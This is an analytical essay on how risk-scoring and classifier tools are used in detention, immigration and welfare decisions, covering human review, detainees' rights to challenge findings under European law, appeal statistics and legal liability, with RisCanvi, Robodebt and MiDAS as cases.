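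Critics are not satisfied with these assurances. Human Rights Watch's *The UK's Discriminatory AI Experiment on Child Refugees* (2026) calls on the government to scrap the plan. The British Association of Social Workers warned of "major safeguarding mistakes", according to Local Government Lawyer's *Home Office unveils plans to implement facial age estimation technology at border*.

The published error rates don't show whether the software would make decisions better or worse, because officers also misjudge ages. A fair test would compare officers' decisions with and without the estimate, and would have to use disputed cases in which the person's age is later established. If a boy looks 20 to officers, the program may also estimate his age as 20 for the same reasons, such as exhaustion after a long journey. The estimate would then seem to confirm the officers' mistake independently, even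 though both errors had the same cause.

### Human review as a defence

The Home Office stresses that an officer will always make the decision. ICE made a similar argument in *Velesaca*, where its lawyers pointed out that a supervisor had the final say after using the risk program. For US agencies, this argument can also determine which safeguards apply. A White House policy of April 2025 requires federal agencies to take extra precautions with "high-impact" AI, such as assessing its effects, training staff and letting affected people appeal. A system counts as high-impact if its output is "a principal basis" for a decision that significantly affects someone's rights or safety.

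DHS, ICE's parent department, has used that definition to exempt several tools that the policy presumes to be high-impact, on the grounds that staff do not rely fully on the tools' output. Emily Froude, an analyst at the advocacy group Democracy Forward who was writing in a personal capacity, calls this a loophole in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance* (2026). She argues that people cannot judge independently once they have seen what a system suggests.

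One of the exempted tools is a surveillance tower that scans the border and alerts agents when it detects what may be a person. DHS maintains that the AI "merely alerts". This argument has some merit, since an agent who looks at the picture can see when the tower has mistaken a cow for a person. But as Froude points out, agents cannot watch the whole border, so they use the alerts to decide where to go. Human review can therefore correct the tower's false alarms but not its failures to detect people.

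Facial recognition makes the reviewer's judgment more important. Immigration agents carry an app called Mobile Fortify, which DHS has described as able to "determine or verify" someone's identity. Froude reports that agents have used such an app to photograph protesters and observers without their permission. Verifying an identity means comparing a face with a picture of the person someone claims to be, while determining one means searching a database, where the chance of a false match rises with the number of people included. In both cases, a match links a face to a record but does not establish that the record is correct or up to date, or that the law allows an agent to detain the person. An agent in the street can check little of this, and a wrongly matched person may not be carrying documents.

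Froude makes the general claim that nobody can review an algorithm's output independently after seeing it, which is harder to accept. Researchers can measure how much an output sways people, and the effect may differ between an agent in the street and a psychologist with a prisoner's file.

### How often Catalan prison staff overrule RisCanvi

Prisons in Catalonia have used a risk tool called RisCanvi since 2009. Staff rate a prisoner on 10 factors, or 43 in the full version, and the program estimates the risk of reoffending, self-harm, violence in prison and breaking the terms of a sentence. The results inform decisions about temporary leave, parole and how strictly to hold someone.

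*Auditoria de l'algorisme RisCanvi* (2024), an audit by the data company Dribia for the Catalan justice department, sets out RisCanvi's short test for violence in prison, which is simple enough to score by hand. A convicted prisoner starts at −3. A history of violence, bad conduct in prison and problems with drugs or alcohol add 3 points each, and lack of money adds 2. The cut-off for high risk is 5. A convicted man with a violent past and no money scores −3 + 3 + 2 = 2, which is low. If staff also record bad conduct, he scores 5, which is high. Experts chose these weights in 2010, while the score for general reoffending uses weights that a program learned from past cases.

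About a hundred staff members act as validators and may set a different risk level from the program's. Jordi Camps, who headed the department's rehabilitation service, estimated that their level matched the program's "in 95% of cases, if not more", according to AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*. His estimate covers the risk level, not the decision on leave or parole, and he stressed that the score alone does not determine whether an inmate is released.

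Deference is only one possible explanation for the 95% agreement between staff and RisCanvi. Most RisCanvi ratings are low. If the program and the staff each independently rated 90% of prisoners low, they would agree 82% of the time by chance. Staff also supply the program's inputs. A psychologist who already considers a man dangerous may record more risk factors, and the program will then give the rating she expected.

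Lack of time is another possible reason. *Las Juntas de Tratamiento en prisión* (Pedrosa, 2025) reports that the boards that decide on leave and on how strictly to hold prisoners made about 45,400 such decisions across Catalonia in 2023, or 872 a week. Each prison has only one board. Some decisions concerned the same prisoner and some were routine, but Pedrosa doubts that the boards can discuss so many cases properly.

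Whether deference to RisCanvi does harm depends on how the program errs. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, checked its scores for 1,881 releases in 2019 against who returned to prison for a new crime within five years. They also built a replacement from a larger set of past releases. These are approximate numbers of people, calculated from their error rates:

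| | RisCanvi | Proposed replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffenders not flagged | 470 of 550 (84%) | 170 of 550 (31%) |
| Others wrongly flagged | 70 of 1,330 (5%) | 370 of 1,330 (28%) |
| Accuracy | 71.5% | 71.2% |

The two models are almost equally accurate but make opposite kinds of mistake. The replacement is much better at finding people who will reoffend, but it would wrongly flag about five times as many who will not. A program that flagged nobody would also be about 71% accurate.

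Dribia also found that RisCanvi missed most reoffenders, and attributed this to a choice of cut-offs that favours avoiding false alarms. The company detected no serious bias by sex, age or nationality in the full version, though the short version made more errors about foreigners' reoffending. When AlgorithmWatch asked, the department had no accuracy figures for women or foreigners, much like the Canadian prison service in *Ewert*. The newspaper Ara reports that the department has defended the tool by citing Dribia's conclusion that it predicts about as well as foreign tools. For general reoffending, however, the full version scored 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is chance, compared with 0.70 and about 0.75 for the American and British tools Dribia mentions.

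Carlos Castillo Ocaranza, the co-author of the 2026 study, describes RisCanvi as about as accurate as human experts and more lenient than prison officials, so prisoners may benefit when staff defer to it. In New York, by ICE's account, its officers departed from their program more often than prison staff depart from RisCanvi, yet almost everyone stayed in detention. A high rate of overruling therefore does not prove that human review protects detainees. Leniency in a compliance classifier would harm detainees, because inspectors who deferred to one with RisCanvi's error rates would clear 84% of the prisons that were breaking the rules.

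Singh and Castillo also show that a prisoner's score can depend on which of several similarly accurate models the prison happens to install. They produced 78 such versions of their replacement. Two versions picked at random gave the same answer for 91% of prisoners, but for roughly 30% of prisoners at least one version disagreed with the others. Singh and Castillo propose giving each prisoner the lowest score that any version produces, so that doubt counts in the prisoner's favour. By the same principle, a compliance classifier would report a possible breach if any version detected one, though this would cause more false alarms.

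### An experiment with risk scores

Researchers cannot easily use field data to separate a tool's influence on staff decisions from other influences. Portela, Castillo and colleagues therefore ran controlled experiments with a machine-learning version of RisCanvi, reported in *A comparative user study of human predictions in algorithm-supported recidivism risk assessment* (2024). Participants read a list of facts about a released prisoner, such as his criminal history, and estimated the chance that he would return to prison for a new crime within two years. Some then saw the program's estimate and could revise their own. The participants included online crowdworkers, students and practitioners of data science and criminology, and professionals who use RisCanvi at work.

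People moved their estimates towards the program's, and their accuracy improved slightly. Participants with relevant training did better than the crowdworkers. The shift in estimates supports Froude's view that an output influences its reviewer, but the gain in accuracy suggests that this influence can be useful. An average gain doesn't rule out harm in particular cases, since people may follow a program when it is wrong and still improve overall because it is right more often.

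One of the researchers, Antonio Andrés Pueyo, had helped create RisCanvi. The participants also knew that nobody's freedom depended on their answers. A professional who could be blamed for a released prisoner's next crime may treat a high score differently. In discussions afterwards, professionals said they would not want a fully automated system. They saw more value in using the program to train staff, make assessments more uniform and double-check difficult cases.

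## Can a detained person challenge the classifier's finding?

The staff who can change a RisCanvi rating work for the prison service. A detainee who disputes a finding about his detention or treatment needs to take the dispute to somebody outside that service, and several treaties give him a right to do so.

### What the treaties require

| Provision | What the detainee can challenge | Who decides | How fast | Possible result |
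|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Convention, Article 5(4) | Whether the detention is lawful | A court | "Speedily" | Release |
| Covenant, Article 9(4) | Whether the detention is lawful | A court | "Without delay" | Release |
| European Convention, Article 13 | A breach of any Convention right, including ill-treatment | A national authority, not necessarily a court | Not specified | An effective remedy |
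| Fourth Geneva Convention, Article 43 (a state's own territory) | Internment | A court or administrative board | "As soon as possible", then at least twice a year | A new decision on the internment |
| Fourth Geneva Convention, Article 78 (occupied territory) | Internment | A body that the occupying power sets up | "With the least possible delay", then every six months if possible | A new decision on the internment |

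A prisoner who accepts his sentence but complains about his cell normally relies on Article 13 of the European Convention, together with the ban on degrading treatment in Article 3. The Covenant has a similar right to a remedy in Article 2(3). Sometimes poor treatment makes the detention itself unlawful. Belgium confined René Rooman, a mentally ill offender who spoke only German, in a psychiatric institution where the staff worked in French. In 2019 the European Court held that his more than 13 years without proper treatment breached both Article 3 and the right to liberty in Article 5. A classifier that found "psychiatric care available" in the institution's records could easily have missed the language barrier.

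The treaties, read with the case law, set five testable requirements. The detainee must receive reasons and be able to see and answer the evidence. Whoever decides must be independent of the detaining authority, act quickly, and have the power to order release or another remedy. In *Neshkov and Others v. Bulgaria* (2015), the European Court set out almost the same list for administrative bodies that handle complaints about prison conditions, and added that their decisions must be binding.

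### A finding of "conditions compliant"

Suppose a prisoner with asthma complains that his cell is damp and that he has had six attacks since April. The prison's complaints office gives his letter and the prison's records to a language model, which outputs a 0.08 probability of a breach. The office replies "conditions compliant". To support this reply, it could send him the score, a passage that the software highlighted as influential ("3 March: ventilation checked, working"), or an explanation generated by the model. According to the explanation, the cell has working ventilation, a nurse saw him after each attack, and the conditions are not severe enough to breach Article 3.

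The score does not give the prisoner a reason for the finding, because he cannot tell from 0.08 whether the model gave the damp little weight or failed to detect it. The highlighted passage helps him more because it gives the date of the check. The check took place before the attacks began, so he can reply that it proves nothing about May. But the passage does not explain why a working fan should outweigh six asthma attacks.

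The generated explanation comes closest to what lawyers mean by reasons, since it applies a legal test to facts the detained person can dispute. But it leaves out the date of the ventilation check, and the reasons it gives may not be the ones that led to the verdict, a problem Raina and colleagues raised about GPT-5.4.

That lack of a guarantee may matter less than it seems. A judge doesn't have to prove that her written judgment records what she was thinking. An appeal court asks whether her reasons support the decision, and can overturn it if they don't. A model's explanation could serve the same purpose if the finding depended on it. But suppose the prisoner proves that the fan broke in April, and the office runs the model again, gets 0.09 and sends a new explanation based on the size of the cell. He could refute one explanation after another without changing the finding. To satisfy the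 requirement, the office would have to adopt the explanation as its own reasons and reconsider the finding if those reasons were wrong.

He also needs the whole maintenance log and his medical notes, not just the line the software picked out. That would be enough to dispute a finding about ventilation. But if he suspects the model often misses complaints written in poor English, he needs its error rates for such complaints, and only the authority or its supplier can produce them. Jeffrey Ewert faced the same disadvantage when he challenged the Canadian risk tools.

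No type of classifier output can make the decision-maker independent. In this example, the complaints office belongs to the prison service, chose the records and set the threshold, so buying the model from an outside company would change little. An ombudsman could use the same model and still meet the independence requirement, as long as she was free to ignore the score and examined the complaint afresh.

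The classifier's main advantage is speed, since it can answer within seconds. The European Court has found that even a few weeks can be too long to decide a challenge to detention, as with the 23 days in *Rehbock v. Slovenia* (2000). But the speed requirement applies to the decision of a court or another competent authority. If a prisoner has to wait for the classifier's finding and then for an internal review before going to a judge, using the classifier has made the process slower.

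The classifier cannot order anything on its own. *Chahal v. the United Kingdom* (1996) concerned a human panel with the same limitation. The United Kingdom detained Karamjit Singh Chahal, a Sikh activist, for six years while it tried to deport him as a threat to national security. A panel that included a senior judge reviewed his case, but it could only advise the Home Secretary, who did not have to follow the advice or disclose it. The European Court held that the panel was not a "court" under Article 5(4). A classifier that recommends moving the prisoner to a dry cell is limited in much the same way, as is a human reviewer whom the prison governor may overrule.

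### Withheld evidence and an opaque tool

People interned in wartime often face a further difficulty, because the authority may keep its evidence secret for security reasons. Hackett and Comninos warn that AI could then create a "double black-box effect", in which even the officials who use the tool do not understand how it works, and they withhold some of what they do know. An internee might learn only that he is "a security risk", and not which facts the tool used or how it got from them to its recommendation.

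Hackett and Comninos cite the lawyer Jelena Pejic, who argues that internees must be told the reasons for their internment in enough detail to take immediate steps to challenge it. She also considers giving reasons part of humane treatment, because not knowing why one is detained causes acute psychological stress. Hackett and Comninos conclude that a tool that cannot give internees meaningful information about the reasons is unlikely to comply with the law of armed conflict.

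A state can let a judge or a security-cleared lawyer read a secret informant's report. Giving them access to a neural network would not let them read the reasons for its finding, so this kind of secrecy needs a different solution.

Even when evidence is secret, letting security-cleared lawyers see it has not always been enough to meet Article 5(4). *A. and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2009) concerned foreign terrorism suspects the government had detained without trial. A court saw all the evidence, and cleared lawyers, called special advocates, could argue about the secret part on the detainees' behalf. The European Court held that each man still had to know enough about the allegations to give his advocate useful instructions. Two of the men had seen evidence about money they had allegedly raised, but not the evidence linking it to terrorism. The Court found a breach of Article 5(4) in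 their cases and in two others.

An unexplained score leaves a similar gap, since a detainee may know every fact that went into the tool and still not know how those facts led to the finding. A government could fairly reply that this does no harm if the review board decides on the evidence and treats the score as background. But that holds only if the board would reach the same decision without the score, which is harder to verify when part of the evidence is secret.

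### Secret scores in two American cases

In two cases, American courts have given contrasting answers on whether the authorities may rely on a score whose method is a trade secret. The scores in both cases rated people, not prisons.

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing from police and driving a car without its owner's consent. The report for the sentencing judge included scores from COMPAS, a commercial risk tool, which rated him as high-risk. The company would not disclose how COMPAS weighed his answers and criminal record. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld his six-year prison term because he could check the information that went into the tool and the judge had other grounds for the sentence. For future cases, the court required a written warning that the method is secret, that nobody had validated the tool on Wisconsin's population, and that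 some studies suggested it rated minority offenders as higher-risk too often.

Loomis could have corrected a wrong conviction date by checking the inputs, but not an unjustified weight. The warning has a related weakness, because judges can learn from it that they should be cautious, but not how much to discount a score. Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote separately that the court had repeatedly asked at the hearing how COMPAS worked and had received few answers.

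*Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017) concerned a Texas school district that rated teachers by their pupils' test results and used the ratings in deciding whom to dismiss. A private company calculated the ratings with secret software, and the teachers' expert could not reproduce them. The district would not promptly correct even known errors, because changing one teacher's data meant rerunning the whole analysis, which cost money and could alter every other teacher's rating. The federal judge thought the teachers had no real way to make sure their scores were right. He suggested that the remedy was to abandon the policy of using secret scores and leave the company's trade secret intact.

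In the Houston case, the judge refused to throw out the teachers' claim that withholding the data behind an algorithm violated due process, and the district settled before the claim went to trial. The United Nations report on the administration of justice slightly overstates this outcome by citing the case as a finding that due process was violated.

The cases can be reconciled because the decisions depended on the scores to different degrees. Loomis's judge could have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS, whereas a Houston teacher could lose a job because of the score. If the prison closes the asthmatic man's complaint because of the 0.08 score, his position is closer to the teachers'. But an official can make any case resemble *Loomis* by writing that the score was only one factor.

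A classifier has a milder form of Houston's problem with corrections. Correcting one prisoner's file changes only his own score, but if the developer retrains the model on the corrected case, the findings for other prisoners may change too.

### European rules in December 2026

EU data protection law mainly restricts decisions made without real human involvement. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a public body may rely solely on automated processing for a decision with legal or similarly serious effects only in limited circumstances, such as when a law authorises it and provides safeguards. This rule can apply even if a person signs the decision. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that a score itself counts as an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. In a 2025 case about an Austrian credit check, it held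 that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the procedure used their data, and that giving them a complicated formula is not enough.

Police and prisons mostly come under a separate law, the Law Enforcement Directive, when they investigate crimes or carry out sentences. The directive also bans purely automated decisions with serious adverse effects unless a law authorises them and lets the person obtain human intervention. But its right of access to personal data, unlike the GDPR's, does not cover information about the "logic involved". Immigration detention usually falls under the GDPR, so someone awaiting deportation may have a stronger right to an explanation than a convicted prisoner.

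In 2022 the Court of Justice ruled that a law on screening air passengers for links to terrorism and serious crime did not allow self-learning systems whose criteria could change without human intervention. It noted that if nobody can understand why a program flagged a passenger, the passenger may lose the right to an effective judicial remedy.

The EU's AI Act goes further than the GDPR by applying its right to an explanation even when a human made the decision. According to the current text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, the right covers decisions that are based on the output of most kinds of high-risk system and have legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Other EU or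 national laws can make exceptions.

In practice, nobody can use this right yet. The Council of the EU (2026) published amendments that postpone both the classification of systems as high-risk and the main duties for systems in sensitive areas, such as policing, migration and the courts, to 2 December 2027. The amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*. A set of slides on the original proposal, the European Commission's *AI Omnibus* (2025), explains that Article 86 may formally apply already but has no practical effect while no system counts as high-risk. Public authorities that use high-risk systems from before 2 December 2027 have until 2 August 2030 to comply, unless the systems' design changes significantly first.

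A compliance classifier might not count as high-risk under the Act. The Act's high-risk list includes systems that help judicial authorities interpret facts and law, so a classifier that a court used to assess prison conditions would probably qualify. The law enforcement entries cover uses such as judging the reliability of evidence or a person's risk of offending, but none clearly covers software that rates a prison for an inspectorate or complaints office. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard's summary of the Commission's draft guidelines, keeping a human in the process would not affect the classification. American agencies, by contrast, have used human review to argue that their tools are not "high-impact".

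All these rights also depend on a decision about an individual. The complaints office makes such a decision if it uses the 0.08 score to reject the asthmatic man's letter. But if an inspectorate gives the whole prison a good score and cancels its next visit, it hasn't made a decision about any individual prisoner, and the prisoners may never learn that the score existed.

The Council of Europe (2024) opened its own AI convention for signature in September 2024. Its article on remedies would require states to give people enough information to contest decisions that an AI system made or substantially informed. This would suit detainees well because it does not depend on a list of high-risk uses. But states may exempt activities that protect their national security, and the convention excludes national defence entirely, so many internees would not benefit.

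The convention is not in force. On 23 October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* listed 21 signatories, of which only the EU had ratified. The convention needs five ratifications, including three from Council of Europe members, and then a waiting period of at least three months, according to BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*. Even if four more signatories had ratified the next day, it could not have taken effect before February 2027.

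For now, a detainee in Europe who wants to challenge a classifier's finding has to rely mainly on data protection law and the older guarantees in the European Convention, which apply whatever technology the authority used.

### How many errors appeals reveal

An appeal can correct one person's case. Appeals are an unreliable check on the classifier itself if most of the people it harms do not appeal, but officials may still rely on them because they assume people will complain about its mistakes.

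Take the invented classifier from the opening section and apply it to 10,000 detainees instead of 1,000 cases. It makes 800 errors, of which 300 are missed breaches and 500 are false alarms. Suppose 5% of the detainees with a missed breach appeal. The rest do not know about the finding, cannot write the language, fear the guards or leave before they could get a hearing. The prisons have lawyers, and appeal against 80% of the false alarms. The appeal body corrects four out of five errors that reach it, and never overturns a correct finding:

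| | Missed breaches | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | 300 | 500 |
| Errors that reach an appeal | 15 | 400 |
| Errors corrected | 12 | 320 |
| Errors left | 288 | 180 |

The appeals remove 64% of the errors that hurt prisons and 4% of those that hurt detainees. If the developer retrained the classifier on the corrected cases, 320 examples would train it to be more lenient and only 12 would train it to be stricter.

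The appeal statistics would also make the classifier look more accurate than it is. It cleared the authorities in 8,800 cases. If 2% of the 8,500 detainees with no real breach also appeal, the body hears 185 appeals from detainees and allows 12. An official could then report that appeals had overturned only 0.14% of the "no breach" findings, although the true error rate among those findings is 3.4%, about 25 times as high.

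AI might increase the number of appeals, which would help. The United Nations report mentions chatbots that give people easier access to legal information, but warns that language models can invent case law. If half the detainees with a missed breach appealed, the body would correct 120 of the 300 errors, ten times as many as before. Inspectors would still have to check a random sample of the cleared cases because 180 errors would remain.

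The value of an appeal also depends on what the appeal body does. Consider the 15 missed breaches that reach it, and suppose the detainees offer no new evidence:

| Method of review | Errors corrected |
|---|---|
| Run the same model on the same file | 0 |
| A person follows the model in three quarters of cases and otherwise decides afresh | 3 |
| A person examines every case afresh | 12 |

Running the same model again on the same file normally gives the same answer. A prompted language model's answers may vary slightly between runs, but a different answer would then be due to chance. Human review makes little difference if the reviewer usually follows the model. It may even be worse than no review, because the file will then show that a second authority confirmed the finding.

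A different model that also missed 30% of breaches would detect 10 or 11 of the 15 if its errors were unrelated to the first model's. But models trained on the same labels are likely to share many errors, such as clearing the 200 cells that a change in the law had made unlawful.

Running the same model again can help when an appeal adds evidence missing from the first file. If the asthmatic prisoner sends in a repair request from April, the model may well give a different answer. But a second run cannot help a prisoner who complains that the model got the law wrong.

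### Could automation speed up review?

Slow review fails to protect detainees, which is the best argument for involving machines. Muršić's final judgment came more than five years after he left the prison. Hackett and Comninos accept that AI could support human decision-making and help manage places of detention more efficiently.

Much of the delay comes from work that requires no judgement. A state that interns 600 people on its own territory must carry out at least 1,200 reviews a year under the Fourth Geneva Convention. If staff spend six hours preparing each file, that takes 7,200 hours a year. Software that collected the documents, translated them and listed what was missing might cut this to two hours a file and save 4,800 hours, while the board still heard every case. A program could also report each internee whose review is overdue, which requires only comparing dates.

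Satterthwaite (2025), the UN's special rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers, writes in *Artificial intelligence in judicial systems* that judicial systems around the world are adopting AI and that individual judges are using it. According to the International Association of Judges' *AI in judicial systems*, she warns in the report against uncritical use and holds that access to a human judge and lawyer is essential. She also wants human judges to decide how courts design and use such tools. In a statement reproduced in Scoop's *States Must Avoid Techno-Solutionism, Keep Judges In Control Of AI Use*, she said that AI "should never be pursued as an end in itself".

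A detainee who has waited a year for a human judge might reasonably prefer an imperfect answer from the classifier today. If it finds a breach, the asthmatic man could be moved to a dry cell that evening, and the prison could appeal afterwards. But a finding of no breach doesn't help him unless he can still reach a judge as soon as he would have without it.

Even a tool that only sets the order of hearings can delay some people's hearings. A board that hears 100 complaints a month needs ten months to clear a backlog of 1,000. If it hears them in order of the classifier's score, most people with justified complaints will be heard earlier, but the asthmatic man, whose score was 0.08, could wait nearly ten months. The board could limit this harm by reserving some hearings each month for the complaints that have waited longest.

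## Who answers when the finding is wrong?

Suppose nobody hears the asthmatic man's complaint in time. In December he has a severe attack in the damp cell, and the lack of oxygen damages his brain. A court later rules that his conditions breached Article 3 of the European Convention, so the finding of "conditions compliant" was a missed breach. A deputy governor had signed the finding. The prison service had bought the classifier and set the threshold for a breach at 0.5. A software company had built the classifier using past complaints, which it paid law students to label.

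The man could try to hold any of them responsible, but he would have to prove something different each time:

| Who | What he must prove | What may block the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The state | That it held him in degrading conditions | He must use the national courts first |
| The deputy governor | Personal fault, and in some countries actual knowledge of the risk | The certificate; legal immunity |
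| The prison service | Carelessness in choosing, testing or using the tool | Immunity; wide discretion over how it runs prisons |
| The developer | A defect or carelessness that caused the injury | Secret design; the argument that the prison made the decision |
| The students who chose the labels | A careless label that changed the finding | One label among thousands; no dealings with the prisoner |

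### Why the state stays liable

The claim against the state is the simplest, because nobody has to explain why the classifier failed. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, set out the general rules in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. Courts treat many of the articles as binding custom, although they are not a treaty. A state commits a wrongful act if conduct attributable to it breaches one of its international obligations. Article 4 attributes the conduct of state organs, from ministers to prison guards, to the state. Article 5 adds private bodies that the law empowers to exercise governmental authority, such as a company that runs a prison. Under Article 7, the state answers for both even when they exceed their powers or disobey instructions.

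The articles do not mention software, but they still apply in this case because prison staff kept the man in the cell. The staff's conduct counts as the state's, whether they relied on a classifier, an inspector or neither. The state must end the breach and make full reparation for the injury.

The government also cannot avoid responsibility by showing that it bought the best classifier on the market. Under the articles, whether fault matters depends on the obligation, and for prison conditions it mostly does not. In *Peers v. Greece* (2001), the European Court found degrading treatment although there was no evidence that the authorities had meant to humiliate the prisoner.

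Outsourcing does not relieve the government of responsibility either. In *Costello-Roberts* (1993), the European Court of Human Rights considered the case of a seven-year-old boy whose headmaster, at a private boarding school in England, hit him three times on the bottom with a gym shoe. The United Kingdom denied responsibility for discipline in private schools. The Court held that a state cannot absolve itself by delegating its obligations to private bodies or individuals, but it also held, by five votes to four, that the punishment was not severe enough to breach Article 3. A government that pays a company to certify its prisons would likewise remain responsible for the conditions in them, and would lose in court if they were bad enough.

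A certificate could help the state in one kind of case, where the danger comes from a cellmate or from the detainee's own risk of suicide. In these cases, the European Court asks whether the authorities knew or ought to have known of a real and immediate risk. A government could argue that it had reasonably relied on a tested classifier that detected no danger.

### Why individual fault is harder to find

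Suppose experts reconstruct the score of 0.08 and find two mistakes. The students had wrongly labelled many complaints about damp cells "no breach". With correct labels, the man's complaint would have scored 0.35. The prison service had also set the threshold too high, when 0.3 would have been sensible:

| | Threshold of 0.5 | Threshold of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Labels as they were (score 0.08) | No breach | No breach |
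| Labels corrected (score 0.35) | No breach | Breach |

Courts usually begin by asking whether the harm would have happened but for the defendant's mistake. The students can reply that it would have, because 0.35 was still below the prison's threshold, and the prison service can reply the same, because 0.08 was below any sensible threshold. Both are right, even though their mistakes together caused the breach to be missed. Courts have ways of dealing with several contributing causes, but the man would first need the training data, the reasons for the threshold and an expert to retrain the model, none of which he needs for his claim against the state.

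Labels copied from court judgments would be even harder to challenge. Judges are generally immune from lawsuits over their rulings, and a developer can say it followed the highest authority available. If a ministry had told the students how to interpret "degrading", the state would again be responsible for the mistake.

The deputy governor's part is easier to judge, because he would have learned of six asthma attacks if he had read the man's letter. But even a careless official may not have to pay. Under Germany's constitution, for instance, the state generally pays for an official's breach of duty and can recover the money from the official only if he acted intentionally or with gross negligence.

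### Compliance certificates as a shield

In American law the deputy governor's best defence would be that he did not know of the risk. The leading case is *Farmer v. Brennan* (1994). Dee Farmer, a transgender woman, sued federal prison officials who had put her in the general population of a men's penitentiary, where she said another prisoner beat and raped her. The Supreme Court held that an official who fails to protect a convicted prisoner is liable only if he knew of a substantial risk of serious harm and disregarded it, not if he merely should have known. An official who knew but responded reasonably is not liable either, even if the harm happened.

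If software had sorted the complaints and shown the deputy governor only "0.08, compliant", he might not have known about the attacks, and a more conscientious colleague who read the letter would be easier to sue. The Supreme Court limited the defence of not knowing by allowing courts to infer knowledge when a risk was obvious. It also refused to protect an official who strongly suspects a danger and chooses not to check, but a certificate of compliance gives an official a reason not to suspect one.

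Prisons have also used certificates from human inspectors as a defense. In *Gates v. Cook* (2004), a case about death row in Mississippi, the state cited the standards of the American Correctional Association, a private body that accredits prisons. A federal appeals court held that meeting those standards was relevant but did not make the conditions constitutional. The prisoners were seeking better conditions rather than money. In a claim for damages against one official, a certificate would probably matter more, because it bears directly on what the official knew.

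The value of a certificate therefore depends on the legal test:

| Test | Example | Effect of the certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions alone | Damp or overcrowding at the European Court | None on whether there was a breach |
| Knew or ought to have known | An attack by a cellmate, at the European Court | Helps if relying on it was reasonable |
| Actually knew | A convicted prisoner suing an American official | Can defeat the claim if no other warning reached the official |

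A classifier can also give an official the knowledge that makes him liable. A score of 0.9 in the deputy governor's inbox would be strong evidence that he knew a cell was dangerous. A prison service worried about lawsuits might fix the cell, but it could also raise the threshold for flagging cells or keep the scores from managers.

### Robodebt and Michigan's fraud findings

Two failures outside detention, in Australia and Michigan, show what accountability for automated decisions has involved in practice. In both cases, government computers used fixed rules that people had written, not a trained classifier.

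Australia's Robodebt scheme looked for people who had received too much welfare. It took a person's income from tax records, spread it evenly over a period, and compared the result with what the person had reported each fortnight. Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost her job and claimed benefits. Averaging would give her an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight of the year, so her truthful reports of no income would look false. If she could not explain the difference, the government would record a debt.

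Michigan's MiDAS system looked for fraud in unemployment claims. In *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc.* (2023), the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, said the system used logic trees and issued a fraud finding against anyone who did not return a questionnaire or who chose certain multiple-choice answers.

| | Robodebt | MiDAS |
|---|---|---|
| Period | July 2015 to November 2019 | October 2013 to August 2015 |
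| People affected | About 433,000 | About 50,000 |
| Errors | At least A$1.763 billion in debts asserted unlawfully | 85% of computer-only fraud findings reversed on review |
| Compensation | About A$112 million in 2021; up to A$475 million more in 2026 | $20 million |
| Final settlement approved | June 2026 | January 2024 |

The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026) records that the government recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 people under the Robodebt scheme. Government lawyers had warned in late 2014 that income averaging might not be lawful, and a tribunal later rejected it in many decisions, but the scheme continued. The court expects the last individual payments by July 2028, thirteen years after the scheme began. About 125,000 people registered for the 2026 settlement, according to AAP's *Australia's biggest class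 action settlement approved*, so the average payment would be roughly A$3,500 after the firm that funded the lawsuit takes its share. AAP puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion.

The Michigan error rate depends on which cases one counts. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that 93% of the fraud findings in an early review were wrong, and Justia's *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019) reports that this review covered 22,000 cases. Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives a fuller count, covering 62,784 findings that nobody had appealed. The state reversed 85% of the 40,195 findings that the computer had made alone and 44% of the 22,589 that it had passed to an investigator. Investigators may have received different kinds of cases, so the gap does not measure how much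 they helped, but their checks left many errors in place. Appeals had resolved only 4,955 other cases, about 7% of the total.

Most of these errors were in the part of the test that needed judgement. The agency said that most of the people it cleared had received money they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud.

In December 2014, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency told Grant Bauserman he owed $19,910. He protested in time, but the agency seized his tax refund the following June. In September 2015 it accepted that he had been eligible all along, and it later returned his money. He and others sued for damages. In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), four of the Michigan Supreme Court's seven judges held that people can sue the state for damages when it violates their rights under the state constitution, unless the constitution leaves enforcement to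 another branch or another adequate remedy exists. The state is liable for its agents' violations whether or not they were following a policy. Two of the three dissenters thought that only the legislature could create such a claim. The third would have kept an older test and refused damages in this case. The case settled for $20 million. Bridge Michigan reports that about 3,200 people shared the money after nearly nine years of litigation.

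#### The officials

In a separate federal lawsuit over MiDAS, claimants sued nineteen agency staff and three contractors. In a 2021 ruling in that case, *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan dismissed the claims against three managers who had not approved or knowingly accepted the unlawful policies. One of them, who had run debt collection, said she knew nothing of the 93% error rate and had no power to stop collecting.

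Two senior officials remained as defendants. The agency's director, whose name appeared on the fraud forms under "authorized by", said she was unaware of any issues with the system. The head of policy said he had advised against using the logic trees for fraud and nobody had listened. In 2023 the Sixth Circuit granted both of them qualified immunity, which protects American officials from damages unless they broke clearly established law. The four claimants still in the case had all received notices and a chance to appeal before they lost any money, and no precedent clearly made that procedure unlawful. The officials did not win on the grounds that the technology was new, because the court had already ruled in 2019 that the use of a computer made no difference to the claimants' rights.

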